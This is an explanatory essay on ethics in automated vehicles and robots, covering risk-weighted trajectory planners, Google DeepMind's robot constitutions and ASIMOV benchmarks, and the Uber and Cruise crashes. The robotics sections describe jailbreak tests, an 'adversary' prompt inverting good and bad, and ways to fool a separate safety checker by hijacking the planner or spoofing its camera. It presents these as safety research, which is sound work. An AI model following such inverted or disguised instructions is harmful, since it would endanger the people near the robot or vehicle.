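- The worst-off person: *J*_M = (the largest *H*)^γ. This term depends only on the greatest possible harm, however improbable. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks it to a size comparable with the other terms.
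- Responsibility: *J*_R = *r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ, where *r*ᵢ measures how far a person is responsible for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

With a weight *w* for each principle, the full cost is:

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − (*w*_B / *n*) *J*_R

Because of the minus sign, the total includes less of the risk to someone who causes the danger, such as a cyclist who runs a red light. Some of that risk always counts, because *r*ᵢ stays below 1. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign a small responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

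In normal driving, the planner adds costs for discomfort and slow progress. It also applies a cap, the maximum acceptable risk, and must choose a path within it if one exists. If no path qualifies, it minimises only the cost of risk. In one simulated test, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap it overtook, because the planner assigned a higher cost to driving slowly than to the extra risk. With a cap of 0.0000001 it stayed behind.

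### Overtake or brake?

Suppose the car is approaching a cyclist and a van is close behind. The car can overtake the cyclist, or it can brake and stay behind, in which case the van may hit it. The probabilities in this example are invented and far higher than in ordinary traffic.

| | Overtake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0 |
| Risk to car's passenger | 0 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 |
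| Risk to van driver | 0 | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010 |
| Total risk | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A planner that minimises total risk overtakes. One that protects the worst-off person brakes, because the worst injury would then be much less severe.

Now suppose the cyclist glances over one shoulder, and the neural network raises the probability of a collision during overtaking from 0.01 to 0.05. The risk to the cyclist becomes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 for braking, so the planner that minimises total risk brakes too. It switches to braking once the probability passes 0.0375. The car acts on this prediction even though the cyclist may never have intended to swerve.

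The planner that protects the worst-off person would brake even if the probability of hitting the cyclist were one in a million. The usual objection to this principle is that it can allow a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that will almost certainly never happen.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner gave the principles equal weight, the "selfish" one minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard one ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners exposed their own car to similar risks, but the ethical planner put other people at less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

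Geisslinger later repeated the comparison using weights from a survey and tested three of the principles separately. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes.

| Planner | Automated car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
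| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all made the biggest difference, since even the selfish planner nearly halved the total harm. The ethical planner reduced the total by only another 2%, but it cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, but harm to people in other vehicles rose more. It increased by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23, while the automated car's increased by 0.51. There were few crashes, so chance may explain part of these differences.

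Compared with the standard planner, the ethical one reduced harm by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists, 51% for people in other vehicles and 23% for the automated car. The German commission's argument for minimising injuries requires every group to gain "in equal measure", so a strict reader could reject the planner. That objection seems odd, though, because the people in most danger gained most.

Protecting only the worst-off person caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, probably because this approach ignored how likely each collision was.

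With the ethical planner, tightening the cap to 0.00001 lowered the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but making it ten times stricter still raised the harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths and will run into a car that slows down in front of them.

The simulated traffic never reacted, so the tests could not cover the responsibility principle or show whether pedestrians would learn to step in front of cars that always give way. The simulated car also followed its planned path perfectly. The planner allowed for uncertainty about where people would go, but not for the car failing to detect someone or mistaking a person for something else. Such errors contributed to crashes in Tempe, Arizona, and in San Francisco.

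Geisslinger had not yet tried the planner on a real car, and the prototype was too slow to drive one. It took about 2.7 milliseconds to plan and assess each path, so 100 paths would take 0.27 seconds, but the car needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Geisslinger expects that processing many paths at once would solve this.

### The debate on crash dilemmas

Public discussion of self-driving cars began with the question of whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone, rather than how it should share out risk. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reported on an online game that collected 40 million decisions on such dilemmas, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories. MIT News reports that in one dilemma, most players chose to spare law-abiding bystanders over pedestrians who might be jaywalking.

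The game made players choose between victims, which affected their answers. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) discusses a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that let people choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that 81.6% appear to have chosen equal treatment and only 17.9% to have chosen to save more lives. A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports instead that 81.6% preferred to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, even the most popular preference in such surveys depends heavily on the options offered.

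Critics also object that these dilemmas are rare and assume certainty. The player knows who will die on each path, whereas a real car has only probabilities. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair reply that simplified cases isolate the moral question, as a laboratory experiment isolates a cause. That is a fair defence of the cases as philosophy, but a car's designers also need to know how much a small probability of death should count against a large probability of injury, and they can't learn this from cases with certain outcomes.

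A car between a truck and a cyclist has to choose its position in the lane. Moving closer to the truck puts more risk on the car's passengers and less on the cyclist. The Munich institute IEAI, which took part in the planner project, points out that even routine decisions about braking and distance determine who is exposed to more risk. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that many philosophers and engineers hold a similar view.

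This is a good reason to study risk instead of dilemmas, but dilemmas can still occur. The planner always returns a path, even when every path will almost certainly hit someone. If one path would kill one person and another would kill two, its total-risk term favours the path that kills one. The German commission could not agree on whether this is right when all three people are already in danger, but it forbids the choice if the one person was safe until the car swerved. The planner's formula distinguishes these cases only if its responsibility term happens to do so.

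Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in a crash rather than take evasive action. This would avoid many choices between victims and make the car's behavior easy to predict. However, braking also distributes risk, as the van in the example shows.

### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open and said that society should agree on them. To show how this could work, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions about two imaginary people. Participants did not know which person they would be, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls. In one question, the options were:

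- A: Person 1 has an 80% chance of suffering harm of 0.6, and person 2 is safe.
- B: Person 1 has a 70% chance of suffering harm of 0.4, and person 2 has a 20% chance of suffering harm of 1.

The total risk is 0.48 in both cases. Someone who wants to spread the risk equally should choose B, and someone who wants to avoid the worst possible injury should choose A.

After removing people who clicked through too quickly, Geisslinger had answers from 247 participants. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equal treatment. For about 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit only about 7% of the time. The principles therefore seem to describe the way many people think about such questions.

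The survey is a much weaker basis for setting the weights in real cars. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of conflicting views is a compromise and not a consensus. The participants also gave considerable weight to protecting the worst-off person, but they might have answered differently if they had seen how badly this principle performs by itself in traffic.

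Letting each owner choose the weights would be worse, because owners could shift risk onto people such as cyclists, who have no say in the car's settings. Research that Geisslinger cites found that people want cars in general to minimise overall risk but prefer to ride in one that protects them.

The exponent γ in the formula is a moral choice too, like the weights. Geisslinger chose it by experiment, to bring the worst-off term into the same range as the others. With the survey's weights and the original numbers in the overtaking example, braking has the lower cost of risk if γ is 10, but overtaking does if γ is 20. A public debate about the weights could therefore overlook γ, which matters just as much.

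Another objection is that one scale can't measure all harms. Geisslinger and colleagues choose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and use the probability of a serious injury for both. As a result, a crash almost certain to cause a serious injury that heals scores nearly the same as one almost certain to kill. Most people would want a car to distinguish between them, and the German commission's example of acceptable programming puts avoiding deaths ahead of avoiding injuries. To make that distinction, the scale would need a number for how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, which is the kind of judgment the designers wanted to avoid.

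Responsibility is hard to measure too. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and the car can't tell which. A driver who swerves may be avoiding something the car can't see. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the criticism is that some of the principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The weights exist to settle such opposition, so it isn't a flaw in itself, but it makes the choice of weights more important.

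### Newer planners and the car makers

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating every risk from the automated car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it uses the car's own planned path, but the other driver can't predict what the car will do and so faces more uncertainty. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That seems wrong, since its harm formula gives very different values for a cyclist and a driver.

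Their own planner can minimise the risk from the car's perspective (egoistic), the risk from the other road users' perspective (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). They simulated 683 scenarios, running each one once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other settings, at three levels of uncertainty about the car's plans. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

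The collective setting did not always make the car more cautious. The car accelerated into a narrow gap in merging traffic when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not. This is sensible, but the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are at an early stage. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other vehicles did not react to the car.

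*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) judges paths by how well they align with human reasons. A choice made this way could be easier to explain than one based on a sum of weighted costs, but someone still has to decide which reasons count and what to do when they conflict.

It is unclear whether any manufacturer uses explicit ethical weights. In 2024 Geisslinger wrote that neither industry nor research had yet worked out how to combine technical and ethical requirements in one algorithm. Companies such as Waymo and Cruise had published reports on their safety concepts, mostly voluntarily, and Geisslinger suggested requiring similar disclosures about how a car's software meets ethical requirements. Disclosure could expose trade secrets, and it would reveal little about a car whose decisions come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

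Regulators could instead test how cars behave in situations where the principles conflict. In some of the simulated scenarios, the paths chosen under different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. But in most scenarios, the selfish and ethical planners drove so similarly that an observer could hardly tell them apart. A regulator would therefore need many test runs to find out whether a car was protecting its passengers by shifting risk onto cyclists.

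## Robots given written rules in plain language

Almost anyone can read a rule such as "do not point a knife at a person" and say whether they agree with it, which few could do with the weights in a car's planner. Until recently, robots could not use rules in that form. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote the reason roboticists gave in 2009 for not building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

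Large language models removed this obstacle. Some newer robots choose their actions with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Designers can give the model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that they place at the start of each request. The rules mainly concern what Sermanet and colleagues call semantic safety, which means avoiding common-sense dangers that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, but a system that only prevents collisions would allow both.

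### Writing the rules by hand and by machine

*AutoRT* (2024) presents an early robot constitution from Google DeepMind. The AutoRT system gathers training data by having real robots carry out tasks. A large model proposes tasks that suit the objects in the robots' camera images and assigns them to one or more robots. The model receives the constitution when it proposes tasks and again when it criticises the proposals.

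People wrote AutoRT's rules, which covered safety and what the robot's body could do. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, thought that a list written by hand would miss too many rare dangers. They had models generate the rules in four steps:

1. The program takes a frame from a video of an ordinary home or office, filmed by a robot or by a person wearing a head camera.
2. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table.
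3. An image generator produces the altered picture.
4. Gemini invents several roles for a robot in that scene. For each role, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, and rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.

The roles matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. One of the resulting rules forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers compare the process to nightmares, which may let people rehearse rare dangers safely.

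The team also used reports of injuries treated at about 100 US hospitals. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into short stories with safer and more dangerous actions. The method can also derive rules from such reports, but the robot constitutions the team tested came entirely from the images.

A program turns thousands of rules into a constitution by going through the list and adding a rule only if it is new and doesn't conflict with those already chosen. Some of the generated rules are still strange. One was that the robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would make a robot useless in most offices. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it.

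### Amending a rule

A short rule usually has exceptions that its author didn't think of. The team's "auto-amending" process asks a language model for a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, and then for an amendment that deals with it. The process repeats until the model finds no more such situations. Sermanet and colleagues demonstrate it on Asimov's first law, paraphrased here:

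| | Rule | A patient needs life-saving surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Do not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing | The robot may refuse to operate, because surgery injures the patient |
| After | The same, with an exception that brings in the aim of minimising harm | The robot may operate |

The original law arguably forbids refusing to operate as well, since the patient will die if the robot does nothing. The amendment resolves this, but it requires the robot to predict how much harm the patient will suffer with and without surgery, when before it only had to recognise that cutting someone is an injury. A wrong diagnosis could make it operate on a healthy person.

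Unlike model checking, auto-amending never covers every case. It stops when the language model generates no further objections, and another model might generate more. After ten rounds, the rules also tend to be long, general and similar to each other.

### Checking an instruction

The model receives the constitution, an image, a description of the robot's role and an instruction, then outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Gemini classifies this as a violation because an unattended stove is a fire hazard. Its output cites the rule about identifying hazards and suggests turning off the stove first.

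Sermanet and colleagues propose running this check in a separate "safety brain" between the model that plans the robot's actions and the software that moves its body, but they did not build the full system. An attacker who took over the planner would still have to get past the safety brain. However, the planner and the safety brain may rely on the same camera, in which case someone who covers the lens or feeds in a false picture would cause the safety brain to apply its rules to the wrong scene.

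### The ASIMOV benchmark

The team published its questions as the ASIMOV benchmark. Some concern the altered images, and others are text only. In one story based on injuries, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and students are about to come through. The model has to judge two actions, putting up "wet floor" signs and leaving without putting them up. Other questions pose moral dilemmas or retell situations from science fiction.

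People then voted on whether the actions were desirable. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, of which 1,140 have human labels. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that agree with the human labels, so random guessing scores about 50%.

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions in two ways. In the normal test, the model simply answered the questions. In the "adversary" test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly if it had one. The table shows some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

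| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once | 650 | 83.0% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

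The best constitution raised the average across the two tests by 25.7 points, but the gain was 47.3 points in the adversary test and only 4.1 in the normal test. The model without a constitution also had a harder task, because it had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. The adversary test is also artificial, since a real attacker is unlikely to tell the model to obey its constitution.

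Much of the score in the normal test probably reflects what the model already knows, because the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% despite containing almost no information. Detailed rules help more when the model's own values are unreliable. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area means the same to a model with reversed values. But the best constitution is as long as a short book, which makes it slow for a model to process and hard for a person to review.

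Amendments improved the 32 generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse, even though the team had used the first law as its example of a successful amendment. Apparently, an exception that helps a robot surgeon can make a rule less useful to a robot in a kitchen.

This kind of score also gives all mistakes the same weight, so forbidding a robot to slice a banana counts the same as allowing it to slice a hand. A robot's owner would want to know how often each kind of mistake occurs.

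### Judging, seeing and acting

A robot can break a rule because its model misjudges a scene, because it misperceives the scene, or because the robot doesn't act on a correct judgment. Most of the benchmark covers only the first cause, since the text questions describe the scene accurately. Researchers likewise supplied the true conditions when they tested the rehabilitation robot.

The generated images often do not test perception, because a model can answer from the text alone. For example, an instruction to swing a chainsaw around is undesirable whatever the picture shows. The team therefore took 59 images by hand for questions such as whether to "place finger under this", where the answer depends on what "this" is. But the evaluation set has no human labels for these images, so they probably contributed little to the scores above.

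In a live test, the model joined a video call and watched a user's table through a camera. The user asked it to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. It recognised a knife and a banana and allowed the cut. When a hand was on the board instead, it gave a 92% violation score and cited its rule against harming living things. In another trial, it rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not call the egg decision a mistake, because people disagree about using animals for food.

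The team also tested commands from jailbreaks, attacks that use clever wording to make a model ignore its safety training. Other researchers had already jailbroken commercial robots. A second model checked seven harmful commands for a self-driving car, such as hitting a pedestrian, against camera images. Without a constitution, it caught five. Still without one, it caught all seven when the prompt told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. With those additions, it caught only five under some constitutions. A checker that rejected every command would have scored 100%, so the test gives little evidence of whether the car could still drive normally.

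| Test | Judging | Seeing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury stories and dilemmas | Yes | No | No |
| Generated images | Yes | Partly | No |
| Images taken by hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commands to a hijacked car | Yes | Yes | No |

No rule can help with a danger that the robot's sensors don't reveal. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to deliver a cake to someone when the package on its back is really a bomb. If the robot has only the text of the request, the instruction complies with any sensible constitution.

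### From ASIMOV to the robots of 2026

The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, puts more weight on perception. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues use images, as well as videos in which a scene becomes unsafe. The model has to notice the danger and call for an intervention in time to prevent an accident. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about the physical limits of a particular robot, such as how heavy a box it can lift.

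In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which has two main models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, plans the steps and talks with people, while a second model turns images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark for this arrangement, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe "tool calls" (commands to other software), can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This is closer to testing action, but refusing a command is still a decision made in software and doesn't show that a moving arm will stop in time.

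The clearest evidence from a physical robot concerns a simple rule about distance. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows a humanoid that stops when a person comes near and starts again once the area is clear. The robot has to see and act, but needs very little moral judgment. The demonstration also does not establish how often the robot fails, which would require many trials with people approaching from behind, crouching or carrying large boxes.

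In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, on two safety benchmarks, with significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety. On policies against harmful content, ER 2 performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* called ER 1.6 the company's safest robotics model to date, and Parada now says the same of ER 2 on tests of safety constraints and human proximity. These comparisons show progress, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a robot also needs to know how often it fails to notice a patient.

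*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest version on 10 November and described it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google also reported a large improvement in resistance to jailbreaks, but did not identify the figure as a score on the new benchmark. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot completed most of its picking and packing operations, but success at this work does not show that the robot obeys moral rules.

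### Wider coverage without a proof

The main advantage of a written rule is that it can apply to situations nobody listed. The rehabilitation robot could recognise "physical problems" only as a condition that engineers had defined and connected to its sensors. A vision-language model with the rule "avoid causing pain" could respond to a patient who winces or holds her knee, even if no designer anticipated either sign. People can also change the rule by editing a sentence. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever someone is near, while a hospital needs robots that can work beside people.

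However, nobody can prove how a model will interpret a written rule. Sermanet and colleagues gave Asimov's three laws to two models and tested them on the benchmark's injury questions. With the laws, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 90.6% to 92.0%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. Chance may explain these differences, since they are small and this part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels. Still, a good result with one model doesn't guarantee the same result with another, so an engineer who replaces a robot's model should repeat all the tests, even if the constitution hasn't changed.

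Even a very low error rate may be too high for a robot that works all day. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Suppose a model judges 99.9% of decisions correctly and its errors are independent. Its chance of making 300 decisions without an error is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one task in four would contain at least one mistake. Most mistakes would be harmless, but the constitution can't guarantee that all of them would be.

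For this reason, Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the constitution alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. This works only if the holes are in different places. Suppose a model misses one person in 100 and a separate distance sensor misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100,000 cases. But if a second program using the same camera replaces the sensor, bright sunlight could blind both at once.

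ER 2's ability to stop for people depends on the model, and Google DeepMind warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A limit on motor force or an emergency stop button wired directly to the power supply would work even if the model misunderstood both the rule and its surroundings. Engineers can test such a safeguard exhaustively because it does only one thing. But it can't recognise peanuts, so it can't protect someone who is allergic to them.

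It therefore makes sense to enforce outside the model the few limits that engineers can state exactly, such as maximum speed and force. The constitution can then restrict the robot further. If the model misreads a rule, the robot might refuse a harmless task, but it could not exceed the limits on speed and force. Refusals can still be dangerous, because a robot that stops halfway through helping a patient out of bed may let her fall.

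## Two self-driving car accidents and what the cars believed

On 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. The car had factory-fitted emergency braking that was separate from Uber's driving software, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving. At 9:58 that evening, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing.

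### Tempe, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had inferred at each moment. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
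| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
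| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gentle slowing |

The car slowed slightly before the last second to prepare for a right turn at the next junction. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

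The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in good time, but the software wrongly predicted where she would go. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, which give its speed and direction, and from a goal that depended on the object's label. For instance, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

The program kept those positions only while the label stayed the same. When the label changed, it treated Herzberg as a new object with a single known position, which is not enough to calculate a velocity. It usually predicted that she would stay still. If the new label lasted a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, beside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the sensors had tracked her across the road for more than three seconds, but the program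 could use only the last tenth of a second of that data to predict her movement.

The software also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the same kind of gap as in the aircraft software that had no concept of volcanic ash. It could still have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

### The rule that delayed braking

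At 1.2 seconds the software first predicted a collision, and its rule for emergencies took effect. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a crash required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, which gave it time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. No alarm sounded when this delay began. After the delay, if braking within the limits could still prevent a crash, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently.

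Uber's engineers included the delay because they worried about false alarms. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's self-driving test cars over the previous 18 months, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, so a needless hard stop could well have hurt someone. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable. The last part of the rule, which prevented hard braking when a crash was certain, is much harder to defend because people are more likely to survive a slower impact.

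The delay was only part of the problem, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The car had about 22 metres left when it predicted the collision. Even if it had started braking immediately, its limits would have made the braking force build up so slowly that it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum deceleration, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

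Volvo's system might have prevented the collision. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had disabled the system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's radar and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands from the two systems. The companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

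### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

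It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The more reliably a machine works, the less closely people tend to watch it. Each test car carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one. That removed a second person who could have watched the road and might have objected to the phone. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the videos. The operator was responsible for watching the road, but the company could have predicted that some operators would stop doing so.

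Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators said they encountered jaywalkers routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Somebody in the company therefore knew that jaywalkers were a danger, but the software did not represent that danger.

Uber halted its tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer suppressed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four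 seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. These assessments were voluntary at the time. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require applications and have experts review them.

### San Francisco: pulling over after the wrong collision

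On 2 October 2023 an empty driverless Cruise taxi set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the taxi and drove off.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined them into a single timeline. The table lists its main steps.

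| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | What the taxi's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The Nissan and the woman are on course to collide | Both paths, but no possible collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | The software loses track of her 0.9 seconds later, then detects her intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead | No reason to brake |
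| −0.25 | The taxi sends a braking command at 19.1 mph | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | A need to pull over |
| 1.83 | It moves off, dragging her | Nobody underneath |
| 5.8 | Her legs are making a wheel slip | A fault in the car's motion |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | Still no trapped pedestrian |

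Cruise's cars pulled over after some collisions to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. Pulling over is sensible after a light knock on the side, because it gets the car out of other drivers' way, but it can be disastrous after a frontal collision with a person. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi pulled over because it had classified the collision as a side impact. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

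According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found two other perception errors. The software had lost track of the woman's location and was wrong about the taxi's own. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* notes that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb. There was therefore little reason for it to pull over, even after a side impact. A camera on the taxi's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

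The rule was also at fault, because it let the taxi move a twentieth of a second after stopping, based on one uncertain diagnosis. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. That seems clearly right, since moving too early can kill someone and a short wait only blocks a lane. He suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have influenced the design.

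It is less clear whether the taxi should have avoided the first impact. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to keep track of someone in such an unusual collision. Koopman replies that a pedestrian stuck in traffic a few feet away was already a warning, and that some drivers would have braked. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but thought a human driver could not have reacted that fast.

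Koopman adds that the taxi had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed for the person's safety. Whether the taxi broke the law is debatable because the law allows actions other than slowing down, but the extra speed left the taxi less time to react to anything unexpected.

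### Too late to intervene, and too little disclosed

Nobody was watching the taxi continuously. A remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. A person on board could have stopped it. Koopman found no sign that the remote staff called the emergency services, and a bystander called them.

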